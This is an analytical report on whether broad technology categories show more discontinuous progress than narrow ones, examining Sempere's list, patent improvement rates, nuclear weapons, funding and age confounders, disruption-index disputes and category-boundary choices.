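Farmer and Lafond's discussion of electricity allows a comparison between a technology and one of its parts. Fuel makes up about 40 percent of the cost of electricity from coal, and a typical plant turns about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. Doubling that efficiency to two thirds, which Farmer and Lafond would consider spectacular, would halve the fuel bill but make the electricity only 20 percent cheaper. The price of coal has shown no long-term downward trend, so about 40 percent of the cost would remain even if power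 plants were free.

Solar power is similar, though less extreme. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, while the other costs of a solar installation and the cost of the electricity fell more slowly. Both examples support the claim that dilution happens in real technologies, but they concern gradual changes and a hypothetical jump, so they don't show how many actual discontinuities dilution has hidden.

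### Improvement rates from patents

If broad fields improved more slowly than narrow ones, a modest advance in a broad field would equal more years of progress, and broad fields might have more discontinuities for that reason alone. Patent data offer a partial test of this. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, divided about 97 percent of the American patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 domains, each containing inventions that serve the same function using the same body of knowledge. They found the domains by overlapping the official American and international classification systems and keeping the overlaps with at least 100 patents.

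Most of these domains have no measured history of performance, so Singh and colleagues estimated their rates from citations. They gave each patent a score between 0 and 1 for how central it is, meaning how often it lies on chains of citations that connect other patents. They then fitted a formula to 30 technologies with known rates of improvement:

$$\text{yearly rate} = e^{\,6.22X - 4.97}$$

where $X$ is the average centrality of a domain's patents. (They also apply a statistical correction, left out here.) A domain with an $X$ of 0.5 would improve by about 15 percent a year, and one with an $X$ of 0.6 by about 29 percent.

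The estimated improvement rates average 19 percent a year but vary widely, and the number of patents in a domain explains only about 2 percent of the variation. The fastest domain, a type of network software, has 64,666 patents and improves by 229 percent a year. The next-largest domain, which covers the use of enzymes to make or detect biological molecules, improves by only 5.6 percent a year. Larger domains do tend to improve faster, and the trend is statistically significant, but 10,000 extra patents add only about 4.5 percentage points to the predicted rate.

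Candles are also a separate domain, with 124 patents and an estimated improvement rate of 2.8 percent a year, one of the lowest in the survey. If candle making is easier to improve than aviation, as Sempere suggested, it still doesn't seem to have improved quickly since 1976, perhaps because fewer people are working on it.

Overall, the patent data give no reason to think that large fields have slow trends that make jumps look bigger. This is weaker than direct evidence about broad fields would be, because the number of patents in a field reflects its activity as well as its breadth. A narrow technology with thousands of engineers would look large. The boundaries of patent classes are also disputable.

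The data can't show discontinuities, because each domain gets a single rate of improvement for the whole period, on the assumption that progress is exponential. A domain that improved by 10 percent every year could have the same rate as one that didn't improve for decades and then advanced abruptly. M'Hamdi and Jeong looked for abrupt advances in a 2026 study, but only in electronic components, so their results can't be used to compare these with a field as broad as aviation.

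### Similar subfields and interlocking parts

According to Singh and colleagues, earlier studies generally found that rates of improvement vary less among the sub-domains of one domain than among different domains. When two technologies improve at similar rates, one takes a long time to overtake the other, and neither can gain much of a lead while some other limitation keeps it out of competition. Large jumps from overtaking should therefore be more common in a category defined by a purpose, such as crossing the Atlantic, than in one defined by a body of knowledge, such as steamship design, even if the two contain the same number of subfields.

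Studies of components suggest another way narrow trends could be less regular. Many writers have described progress as an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens. According to Singh and colleagues, Clayton Christensen's 1992 work on disk drives found that the flattening for individual components was specific to each firm. They add that an apparent flattening in one technology for printing circuits on chips turned out to be temporary. A firm that got stuck and then adopted a better component might show a pause followed by a jump, while the industry's record rose smoothly because some other firm was always ahead. This fits Grace's intuition about Volkswagens, but Christensen's finding is about slowdowns and doesn't show how often jumps followed.

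How fast a technology improves may depend more on how tightly its parts are linked than on how many it has. Singh and colleagues cite work by McNerney and colleagues (2011) on design complexity, and conclude that technologies whose components interact less tend to improve faster. They think this may be why software dominates their list of the fastest-improving domains, since programmers try to write modules that they can change separately.

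Interaction between parts could affect jumps as well as average rates of progress. Suppose one in ten attempts to redesign a part succeeds. If the part works independently, engineers can use each success immediately. If three parts have to change together, and the new version is better only when all three redesigns succeed, one attempt in 1,000 works. Progress is then a hundred times less frequent, but each success improves three parts at once.

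On this reasoning, a broad field should improve in many small steps if its parts are separable, and in fewer, larger steps if they interlock. Counting subfields would treat both kinds of field as equally broad. None of these datasets records both how a technology's parts interact and when its performance jumped, so nobody has yet tested the prediction on real discontinuities.

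## Could talent, money and age explain a difference?

Broad fields may differ from narrow ones in ways other than their number of subfields. In answering the objection about breadth, Sempere suggested that broader fields could attract more talent and funds. Broad fields may also be older, which would have given them more chances to produce a discontinuity.

Broad categories didn't have more big discontinuities than narrow ones on Sempere's list, so there is no excess for money to explain. But a difference in money could mask an effect of breadth. If broad fields have more money, and money produces discontinuities, then equal numbers mean that something else about breadth makes discontinuities less likely.

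### Confounder or mediator?

There are at least three ways in which breadth, money and discontinuities could be connected.

In the first, importance comes before both breadth and money. People badly want better transport, say, so they try many different approaches and also spend a lot. Funding then acts as a confounder. (Strictly, the common cause is importance, but adjusting for funding removes the distortion as long as importance leads to discontinuities only through money.)

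In the second, breadth attracts funding. Investors like a field with many subfields because a failure in one doesn't ruin the rest. Funding is then a mediator, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect of breadth.

A third possibility is that the discontinuity comes first, drawing in money and people who then start new subfields. Sempere judged each technology's breadth as of 2020, so aviation may count as broad partly because the Wright brothers succeeded.

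The same data can fit the first two stories equally well. Here is an invented example with 100 broad fields and 100 narrow ones:

| Fields with a discontinuity | Well funded | Poorly funded | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 32 of 80 (40%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 34% |
| Narrow | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16% |

Broad fields are 18 points ahead of narrow ones overall, but there is no gap between broad and narrow fields with the same funding. The true effect of breadth is zero if a field's importance causes both its breadth and its funding, but the full 18 points if breadth attracts the funding.

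Under either explanation, a forecaster who knows only that a field is broad can put its chance of a discontinuity at 34 percent. Under either, a forecaster who also knows the field's funding should ignore breadth and say 40 or 10 percent, depending on the funding. The explanations lead to different forecasts only when a field's breadth changes. When a narrow field branches out, its chance should rise from 16 to 34 percent if breadth attracts money, but stay at 16 percent if importance was responsible for the difference.

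Broad and narrow fields produced discontinuities at the same rate on Sempere's list. If that were true of real fields in general, and they had the funding pattern in the table, breadth would have to roughly halve the chance of a discontinuity among equally funded fields. Dilution could have that effect, but nobody has the funding figures to check.

### Total money and concentrated money

A broad field can have a larger budget than a narrow one and still spend less on each subfield. Whether that matters depends on how the chance of a jump responds to spending. Suppose a subfield that spends $x$ can expect $c\,x^b$ jumps, where $c$ and $b$ are constants. If a field divides a budget $B$ equally among $n$ subfields, it can expect

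$$n\,c\left(\frac{B}{n}\right)^b = c\,B^b\,n^{1-b}$$

If $b$ is 0.5, returns diminish, and spreading the money over ten subfields produces about three times as many jumps as spending it all on one. If $b$ is 2, perhaps because nothing works until someone has built a huge factory, spreading the money produces a tenth as many.

Governments seem to have concentrated spending on three of the seven narrow technologies with big discontinuities. Sempere credited wartime radar to "massive, parallel, state funding". For rockets, he compared the cost of the German missile programme to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. For spaceflight, he cited the start of the space race. Only one of the five broad categories with big discontinuities, nuclear technology, had such an obvious crash programme.

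The dates fit this explanation less well. Sempere put the first big discontinuity in radar in 1934, before the war, and the first in rockets in 1888, more than half a century before the V-2. Only spaceflight, at 1957, clearly coincides with the burst of spending. War spending doesn't always produce a big jump either. Sempere thought several wars had probably sped up submarine development, but he rated the discontinuity in submarines as small.

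Smaller sums can also concentrate effort. The *Daily Mail* offered a large cash prize for the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and several teams were preparing to compete for it in 1919. Grace attributes most of the eight-year gap between the first two working Atlantic telegraph cables to a lack of support. Cyrus Field seems to have led all five attempts to lay a cable, put in his own money and kept raising more. His persistence may have brought the Atlantic telegraph years earlier, although Grace doubts it changed the size of the jump much.

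At least one large discontinuity had no obvious surge of money behind it. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which a material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) to more than 90 kelvin. A year earlier the record had been around 30, which theorists had thought was about the limit. Grace describes this case in terms of unexpected materials and doesn't mention unusual spending.

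### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is the best-known example of a technology that jumped after a burst of spending. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures the jump in energy per unit of weight at about 7,000 years of progress. With a straight-line trend, or an exponential one that leaves out early gunpowder, the jump is still more than 3,000 years. These figures are slightly too low, because the bomb's weight includes its casing and machinery while the weights for earlier explosives don't.

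Grace puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about \$23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. About 90 percent went to building factories and producing the material for the bombs.

However, the bombs weren't a cheap way to make an explosion. The pilot of the Nagasaki mission reportedly told an admiral that his bomb had cost about \$25 million, or \$335 million in 2014 dollars. It was equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT, and the nine bombs that the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests to about 180,000 tons. That gives these costs, in 2014 dollars:

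| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | \$5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | \$10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of making one more | \$16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including the cost of the project | \$111,000 |

The cost figures for conventional explosives cover only the material, not the rest of the bomb, so they may be far too low. AI Impacts calls the evidence on cost weak and has no long-run price trend to measure a discontinuity against. But there is no sign of a sudden gain in cost-effectiveness alongside the 7,000-year jump in energy per weight.

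In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) considers a theory that would explain this. Suppose every possible project gets a little cheaper each year, and people start each one as soon as it becomes worth the money. Nobody would find a spectacular bargain, because someone would have started the project earlier, when it was merely a good deal. A technology could still suddenly become much better, but only at great expense.

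The bomb's history doesn't fit this theory, though the bomb seems to at first. Nobody had considered the project and turned it down as too expensive. A few years earlier, even physicists generally thought such weapons were impossible, and once governments took the idea seriously, they thought it worth a significant fraction of GDP. Grace also points out that one nuclear weapon needs one aircraft, while the same explosive power in small bombs needs many aircraft and crews, which cost much more than the bombs. So the cost of delivering a given amount of explosive power may have fallen abruptly after all.

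Money made the atomic bomb possible in 1945, but AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump to the gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei. A government that spent \$23 billion on better chemical explosives would not have closed that gap.

The expense may also have affected the jump by limiting trial and error. The first version of an invention is usually poor, as the first laser was, and its makers improve it by trial and error. A researcher at AI Impacts has suggested that the Manhattan Project skipped this stage because the bomb's material was so scarce and the project needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret. If so, expensive experiments can make progress more abrupt, because the public trend includes no mediocre prototypes.

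### Is a jump in spending a jump in technology?

AI Impacts counts it as a discontinuity when a metric gets far ahead of its trend, whether the cause was a new idea or more spending. Someone who wants to predict discontinuities may still prefer to separate the two causes.

Suppose the output of a technology is its efficiency multiplied by the money spent on it. Efficiency normally grows by 2 percent a year and spending by 3 percent, so output grows by about 5 percent. If spending rises tenfold in one year while efficiency improves at its usual pace, output has a discontinuity of about 46 years, but output per dollar stays on trend.

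In an online discussion of Sempere's estimate, one participant wanted to separate jumps caused by spending from technological discontinuities, because a forecaster can model budgets and judge whether a sudden increase is feasible. Another replied that sudden increases in investment had caused several of the discontinuities in AI Impacts' collection. Someone worried about being caught unprepared should count both kinds, but the base rate for jumps caused by spending should depend on how easily anyone could multiply the budget.

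A tenfold increase in spending is usually easier to afford in a narrow field than in a broad one. A single rich backer might multiply the budget for one kind of ship, but could hardly do the same for all transport. If spending causes many discontinuities, narrow categories could have more of them for that reason alone.

Real cases often combine unusual spending with new ideas. The George Washington Bridge, between New York and New Jersey, was a large discontinuity in bridge spans. Grace notes that it was the world's busiest motor bridge as of 2016, so the crossing may have justified unusual expense. But the bridge was also much thinner for its length than earlier suspension bridges, because of a new theory of bridge design.

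### Do large fields produce fewer new ideas?

If breakthroughs rose in proportion to talent and money, a scientific field with ten times as many papers should have ten times as many breakthroughs. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) found a much weaker relationship, using 90 million papers in 241 subjects and 1.8 billion citations. It measured the size of a field by the number of papers published in it in a year.

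To judge whether a paper displaced earlier work, they used the disruption index:

$$D = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

Here $N_F$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_B$ the number that cite both, and $N_R$ the number that cite only the references. A paper scores close to 1 if later researchers cite it and stop citing its references, and below zero if most papers that cite it also cite its references.

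The first two columns of results below come from Chu and Evans, and multiplying the second by the size of the field gives the third:

| Papers per year in the field | Share with $D$ above zero | Share in the top 5% for disruption | Number in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A paper in the largest fields is about one-fifteenth as likely to be highly disruptive as a paper in the smallest, but the largest fields have about seven times as many highly disruptive papers in total. The results suggest that money and talent bring less novelty per researcher as a field grows, but not that a larger field is less likely to have a breakthrough.

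Chu and Evans offer two explanations. Researchers who can't keep up with the number of new papers may rely on well-known ones, and so many new ideas may compete for attention that none gets enough to spread. In line with this, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next rose from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000.

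As with patents, though, a large field isn't necessarily a broad one. Chu and Evans acknowledge that progress may now happen in fields narrower than the subjects they studied, but they had no precise way to classify papers at that level. They also can't rule out other causes.

Trends in technology can stay smooth while the effort behind them grows enormously. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that each doubling of the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Steadily rising funding may therefore sustain a trend without causing a jump above it. A burst of funding is a more plausible cause of a discontinuity than funding that has long been high.

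### The dispute over large teams

Money also buys larger teams, and researchers disagree about whether those make breakthroughs more or less likely. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), Wu, Wang and Evans studied more than 50 million teams and concluded that small teams tend to introduce disruptive ideas and large teams tend to develop existing ones. The version they published in 2019 became one of the most cited findings about scientific teams.

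*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) argues that the finding is largely an artefact of the disruption index. Large teams cite more references, and the more references a paper has, the more likely a later paper is to cite at least one of them alongside it, which lowers $D$. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had similar numbers, the relationship reversed, with larger teams scoring higher.

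Huang and Xie also tried a new index, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. Across about 47 million papers, the average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index was also much better than the old one at picking out papers that had won Nobel Prizes and other honours. But they don't claim that adding people to a team makes its work more disruptive, since larger teams may have more resources or choose different topics.

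Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) defended the original finding the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, objecting that the new index counts almost any important paper as disruptive. An obscure reference has few citations, so a famous paper nearly always scores close to 1 against it, and a long list of obscure references outweighs the few that mattered. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that scored negative on the old index, 106 scored positive on the new one.

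They also compared papers with equal numbers of references in a sample of 9.4 million articles. Teams were more likely than single authors to be in the bottom 5 percent for disruption, especially teams of ten or more. This is good evidence that large teams do more work that builds heavily on earlier papers. It doesn't show that they produce fewer highly disruptive papers, because a group can have more papers at both extremes. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) had already reported that larger teams score lower on average, even after allowing for references, citations and date.

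If long reference lists lower $D$, and papers in large fields have longer lists, some of the decline that Chu and Evans found could be an artefact. Their result about the ranking of famous papers is safer because it doesn't use the index. A study of 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents, summarised in *Pandora's Box* (2023), used a similar index, so its finding that rising output hadn't brought a significant rise in innovation calls for the same caution.

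None of these indices measures jumps in performance, as one example from the dispute shows. In 1995 a team made a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of very cold matter, from sodium atoms. It was more than a hundred times larger than the rubidium condensate another team had made shortly before. A hundredfold gain within months sounds like a discontinuity, though two points are too few for a trend. But later papers usually cited the sodium paper together with the rubidium one, so the sodium paper's $D$ was −0.55, well into the range for papers that develop existing ideas.

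### Age and length of exposure

Age is a simpler confounder than money, and the broad categories on Sempere's list are older. By the start dates in his database, 17 of the 21 broad technologies began before 1750, compared with 13 of the 29 narrow ones (p = 0.02 by Fisher's exact test). For the few entries without a start date, the count uses the earliest date in his other columns.

Thousands of extra years may add few chances for a discontinuity, since discontinuities seem to have been rare for most of history. Most of those that AI Impacts found came after 1800, although Grace warns that this could reflect better records. Sempere found only one big discontinuity before 1850, in printing. Counting only the years since 1750, the broad categories had existed for an average of 237 years by 2020 and the narrow ones for 202. At a rate of 0.1 percent a year, a broad category would have a 21 percent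 chance of a discontinuity in that time and a narrow one 18 percent, so age favours the broad categories by only about three percentage points.

A fairer comparison allows for age by dividing the number of first big discontinuities by the total years that technologies had gone without one. Leaving out printing, broad categories had 4 in about 4,200 years and narrow ones had 7 in about 5,300. The rate for broad categories is about 0.7 times the rate for narrow ones, with a 95 percent interval of 0.2 to 2.5 times. Narrow categories now have a small lead instead of a tie, but it could easily be due to chance.

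Age also explains why the average wait for a first big discontinuity was longer in broad categories than in narrow ones (105 years against 79). A young technology can't have had a long wait. Polymerase chain reaction, which Sempere dates to 1971, could have waited 49 years at most. Splitting the cases by age reverses the result:

| Average wait | Began before 1750 | Began after 1750 |
|---|---|---|
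| Broad | 129 years (3 cases) | 31 years (1 case) |
| Narrow | 151 years (2 cases) | 50 years (5 cases) |

Broad categories had shorter average waits than narrow ones among both old and young technologies. They had a longer average wait overall only because more of them were old. This pattern, known as Simpson's paradox, is a good reason to distrust the overall comparison. But the comparison by age isn't strong evidence either, because one of its four averages comes from a single technology.

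Chu and Evans had the same difficulty with far more data, because scientific fields tend to grow as they get older. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they allow for the calendar year and find that size still matters. Publishing ten times as many papers steadied the ranking of famous papers about as much as 15 years of ageing did. They still couldn't rule out that fields first settle on a set of famous papers and then grow because of it.

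### Why twelve cases are too few

Sempere's list is much too small for the obvious solution, a regression that includes breadth, funding, age and historical period together. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten cases of an outcome for every factor in such a model, so 12 big discontinuities are enough for breadth alone. Four factors would need about 40 big discontinuities, or roughly 170 technologies if 24 percent of them have one. Even that would only make the estimates reasonably stable, and detecting a modest effect would take more.

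Splitting the data into groups has the same problem. Dividing the list by breadth, funding and age, with two levels of each, makes eight groups that average six technologies and one or two big discontinuities each. Changing one rating could double a group's rate or reduce it to zero.

Adjustment also widens the margin of error when the factors go together. Before any adjustment, the odds of a big discontinuity in a broad category are about the same as in a narrow one, but the 95 percent interval runs from about a quarter of the odds to 3.7 times. If $r$ is the correlation between breadth and funding, adjusting for funding multiplies the standard error by roughly

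$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.7 between breadth and money would make the standard error 1.4 times as large, and the interval would then run from about a sixth to six times. A stronger correlation makes it more important to separate the two effects, but also harder to do so with the data.

Sempere's database has no spending figures. Someone would have to collect them for each technology in the years before its discontinuity, because breakthroughs also attract funding.

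## How far does the result depend on how the categories are drawn?

Even with good data on funding and age, the comparison would still depend on 50 labels of "broad" or "not broad", which Sempere chose partly by intuition. Changing three of them is enough to break the tie in big discontinuities in favor of either group.

### Changing three labels

The recodings below are this report's own. In the first, spaceflight, radio and the automobile become broad because each has several parts that can advance separately. In the second, those three stay narrow, and aluminium, petroleum and printing become narrow because aluminium is a single metal, petroleum is a single raw material, and printing does one job. These choices are debatable, as are the original labels.

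| Coding | Big: broad | Big: narrow | p-value | Medium or big: broad | Medium or big: narrow | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere's own | 5 of 21 (24%) | 7 of 29 (24%) | 1.00 | 11 of 21 (52%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 0.25 |
| Three more broad | 8 of 24 (33%) | 4 of 26 (15%) | 0.19 | 14 of 24 (58%) | 7 of 26 (27%) | 0.04 |
| Three more narrow | 2 of 18 (11%) | 10 of 32 (31%) | 0.17 | 8 of 18 (44%) | 13 of 32 (41%) | 1.00 |

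For big discontinuities, broad categories are 18 points ahead in the first recoding and 20 points behind in the second. Neither difference is significant.

Each of these recodings is a harsh test because it moves three of the six technologies in the same direction, and all six had a big discontinuity. There are 64 ways to label the six as broad or narrow. The percentage with a big discontinuity is higher for broad categories than for narrow ones in 22 of the 64, lower in 22, and within a percentage point in the remaining 20.

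The combined count of medium and big discontinuities depends less on the labelling. Broad categories are ahead under all 64 labellings, though the margin ranges from 4 to 31 points. If the second recoding also labelled timekeeping as narrow, broad categories would be a point behind.

Only one of the 64 labellings, the first recoding in the table, gives a p-value below 0.05 for the combined count (p = 0.04). That isn't good evidence for the hypothesis, because it comes from choosing among many labellings and more than one outcome after seeing the ratings. But a researcher who published only that labelling, with a sentence on why spaceflight, radio and cars are broad, would seem to have confirmed that breadth matters.

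Mistakes in the labels can also hide a real difference. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels in each group is wrong, and the mistakes have nothing to do with discontinuities. Each group then contains some members of the other, and

$$\text{observed gap} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true gap}$$

If a fifth of the labels were wrong, a true gap of 24 points would look like about 14. The sample of 50 was too small to detect even the full 24 points reliably.

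### Where does a technology end?

Sempere had doubts about several boundaries. He called candle making "too general a category", almost as general as burning things for light, but later coded it as narrow. He also coded rockets as narrow, although he noted that the Wikipedia category includes both fire arrows and space rockets. He coded ceramics as broad, although he had written that he mostly meant pottery.

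Changing those three labels to match his notes makes little difference. Big discontinuities then appear in 6 of 22 broad categories (27 percent) and 6 of 28 narrow ones (21 percent), with a p-value of 0.74. This is a fairer test than the two recodings above, because he wrote the notes before he compared broad and narrow fields.

Where a category's boundaries are drawn can also determine whether a discontinuity is counted at all. Sempere gave the diesel car a medium discontinuity because its engine was much more efficient than a petrol engine, though he called the entry a "half-way category error" and thought the diesel engine would have been a more natural one. A diesel engine is a type of internal combustion engine, but he did not count its efficiency gain as a discontinuity in that wider category. He answered "probably not" there, adding that if there was a discontinuity, it was the jet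 engine.

He was also unsure where the transistor category should begin, since triodes (a type of vacuum tube) and other amplifiers serve a similar function. The accidental swap of the transistor's rating with the diesel car's does not affect the comparison as long as both technologies have the same label. But if the transistor is counted as broad, broad categories have the higher rate of big discontinuities under the original ratings (27 percent to 21) and the lower rate under the swapped ones (23 percent to 25).

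### Counting the same advance twice

Rockets and spaceflight overlap heavily, but each counts as a narrow category with a big discontinuity. Merging them would leave 6 of 28 narrow categories with a big discontinuity, or 21 percent instead of 24.

Merging overlapping entries can also raise the rate. Film and photography overlap, and Sempere found no discontinuity in either, so merging them would raise the rate for broad categories from 24 to 25 percent. Whether the rate rises or falls depends on whether the merged entries had discontinuities, so a researcher who merges only the famous cases will introduce a new bias.

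The overlaps also make it unclear which category an advance should count toward. Sempere listed Kiva's warehouse robots, which Amazon uses, as a possible discontinuity in automation, but they could as easily have gone under robotics. Ford's production methods count as a discontinuity in the automobile, though they were also an advance in automation. Counting an advance in every category it touches would favour broad categories, which overlap with more of the others, while counting it only in the most specific category would favour narrow ones.

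### Categories named after a breakthrough

Polymerase chain reaction is on the list because it worked. If it had failed, Wikipedia would probably have no history of it for Sempere to read. If the entry had been "methods of copying DNA", he would have had to compare polymerase chain reaction with earlier methods, and another method might have been the more important advance.

Like the problem with metrics that start from zero, this problem is probably worse in narrow categories, because an invention can easily become a narrow field of its own.

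Sempere's database has a column for whether the discontinuity came at the beginning of the technology. He answered yes for five: nuclear technology, spaceflight, polymerase chain reaction, cycling and multitrack recording. Only nuclear technology is broad. Here is what happens if those five discontinuities don't count:

| Outcome | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 4 of 21 (19%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
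| Any size | 13 of 21 (62%) | 14 of 29 (48%) |

Broad and narrow categories remain nearly tied for big discontinuities, but the broad categories' lead in discontinuities of any size grows from 5 points to 14. Naming categories after breakthroughs may therefore have hidden a small part of the effect of breadth, although five cases are too few to establish this.

The labels might have a similar problem, since Sempere already knew the ratings when he assigned them. Even a bias too small for the rater to notice could create a gap. Suppose a rater labels 50 percent of the fields with a big discontinuity as broad (6 of 12), but only 39 percent of the fields without one (15 of 38). Then 29 percent of the broad categories have a big discontinuity, compared with 21 percent of the narrow ones, a gap of 8 points. The bias could equally well run the other way, if the rater thought of a field with one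 famous breakthrough as being about that breakthrough and so labeled it narrow.

### Reference classes and map boundaries

Part of this is the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing in the case itself determines which class to use.

Suppose a forecaster wants the chance of a big discontinuity in electric scooters. Sempere's list offers at least three answers:

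- Scooters are a narrow technology, and 7 of 29 narrow technologies had a big discontinuity (24 percent).
- They are a means of transport, and 3 of 8 vehicle entries had one (38 percent). The eight are aviation, cycling, rail transport, spaceflight, submarines, the automobile, the diesel car and the motorcycle.
- They have two wheels, and neither of the two-wheeled vehicles on the list had one (0 percent).

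The usual advice is to use the most specific class that still has enough cases. Two cases are clearly too few, but people could reasonably disagree about whether eight are enough.

Geographers have a related difficulty, called the modifiable areal unit problem, which is that statistics about places depend on where someone draws the boundaries. If three of a town's 12 streets have had a burglary, the share of streets with a burglary is a quarter. If the council then divides the town into three districts of four streets, the share of districts with a burglary could be a third, two thirds or all, depending on how many districts those three streets fall in.

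A list of technologies has both the areal unit problem, which arises when someone decides what the categories are, and the reference class problem, which arises when a forecaster chooses between them. The second problem remains even if everyone agrees on the categories. Unlike areas on a map, technologies have no fixed locations to limit which ones can be grouped together.

Sempere's list has separate entries for radio, radar, television, the telephone, the transistor and the oscilloscope. Three of these six narrow categories had a big discontinuity. Another editor might have covered all six in a single article on the history of electronics. The list would then have 22 broad categories, of which 6 had a big discontinuity (27 percent), and 23 narrow ones, of which 4 did (17 percent). Merging the six entries would create this 10-point gap without changing any rating or any other entry's label.

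### The dispute over disruptive papers and patents

The same difficulty arises in a much larger literature on papers and patents. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, applied the disruption index $D$, which Chu and Evans also used, to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The index is high when later work cites a paper but not its references. Average scores fell steeply in every field, for example from 0.36 in 1945 to zero in 2010 in the physical sciences.

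Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced most of the fall to records with no references. Nobody can cite the references of a paper that has none, so $N_B$ and $N_R$ are both zero, and the score is

$$D = \frac{N_F}{N_F} = 1$$

as soon as one later paper cites it. That is the highest possible score, and a paper with a missing reference list gets it automatically. Polymerase chain reaction has a similar advantage on Sempere's list, since anything without a recorded past looks completely new.

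A few such records can dominate an average. If 10 percent of papers score 1 for this reason and the rest average 0.05, the overall average is 0.145. If better record-keeping cuts that share to 2 percent, the average falls by more than half, to 0.069, even though the other papers are as disruptive as before.

Holst and colleagues found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the original histograms, but they were still in the averages. Without them, the decline almost vanished for papers and became much smaller for patents. Removing them had a similar effect in all five patent categories, from chemicals to electronics. The researchers also checked random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references.

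In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that their critics had counted other kinds of document as papers. Holst and colleagues had used a different database for part of their analysis, and a fifth of the records that Park and colleagues could match and classify weren't research. They included editorials, obituaries, book reviews and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which usually cite nothing. The share of non-research records fell from 40 percent in 1945 to 8 percent in 2010, so on this view the missing references mostly reflect a change in the kinds of document in the database.

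Park and colleagues then repeated their analysis with their critics' adjustment for records without references, and still found a significant decline. Scores fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. The team compares the decline for papers to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. For papers, the unadjusted fall was 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, and the adjusted fall is only about a fifth as large. For patents, the unadjusted fall was 0.24 in computers and communications and 0.35 in drugs and medicine, and the adjusted fall is roughly half as large. This comparison is rough because the adjusted figures also allow for changes in citation habits, but it suggests that most of the measured decline in papers came from what was in the sample,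 and that a smaller decline may be real.

The dispute hasn't ended. On 12 August 2026, *Nature* published a version of the critique and a reply from Park and colleagues. The published critique has a softer title, which says that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. VUB, the Brussels university where most of the critics work, announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, while INSEAD, Park's business school, announced that a large decline remains. The Economist concluded that the question is still open. It also mentioned a separate objection from Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), who argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that as more work appears there is more to cite, which should lower the average score even if research doesn't change. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) go further in *The disruption index does not measure scientific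 innovation*.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found a decline. Three of the five people who compiled the list are Park, Leahey and Funk, but it includes exceptions and studies that don't use citations. One of the latter scored 11,000 images of Japanese woodblock prints by how far they departed from earlier images. Disruptiveness fell over time in the collection as a whole but was stable within particular schools of artists, which can happen if the mix shifts towards schools whose prints had always scored lower. Whether a study of these prints finds a decline therefore depends on whether it treats them as one category or looks at each school separately.

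Another study found that the share of papers with a disruption score above zero fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. The rate of breakthroughs can therefore fall even when their number doesn't, and the rate also depends on which documents are counted as papers.

In *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026), the choice of unit mattered less than which citations the database contained. The paper compared patents from different countries using American records. American patents scored lower on disruptiveness than European and East Asian ones, whether the researchers counted single patents or families of patents for the same invention. But when they added the foreign patents that an invention cites, many European and Asian patents that had seemed highly disruptive no longer did.

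These studies show that decisions about what to include can change a result even when there are millions of records. A larger version of Sempere's list would also need rules for those decisions.

### Drawing the categories first

One critic of research on discontinuities complained that anyone free to pick the technology, period and metric can find any pattern they want. The obvious answer is to make those choices before looking for discontinuities.

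A researcher could start from a fixed hierarchy that somebody else made for another purpose, such as an old patent classification, and measure a category's breadth by the number of subfields listed under it. The hierarchy should be older than the discontinuities. For example, a classification from 1900 could be used to study jumps between 1900 and 2000. Then no category could have been named because of a breakthrough in that period, or be broad because of the investment that followed one. Some inventions wouldn't fit any category, so the researcher would need a rule for them in advance, such as assigning each to the category of technology that does the same job.

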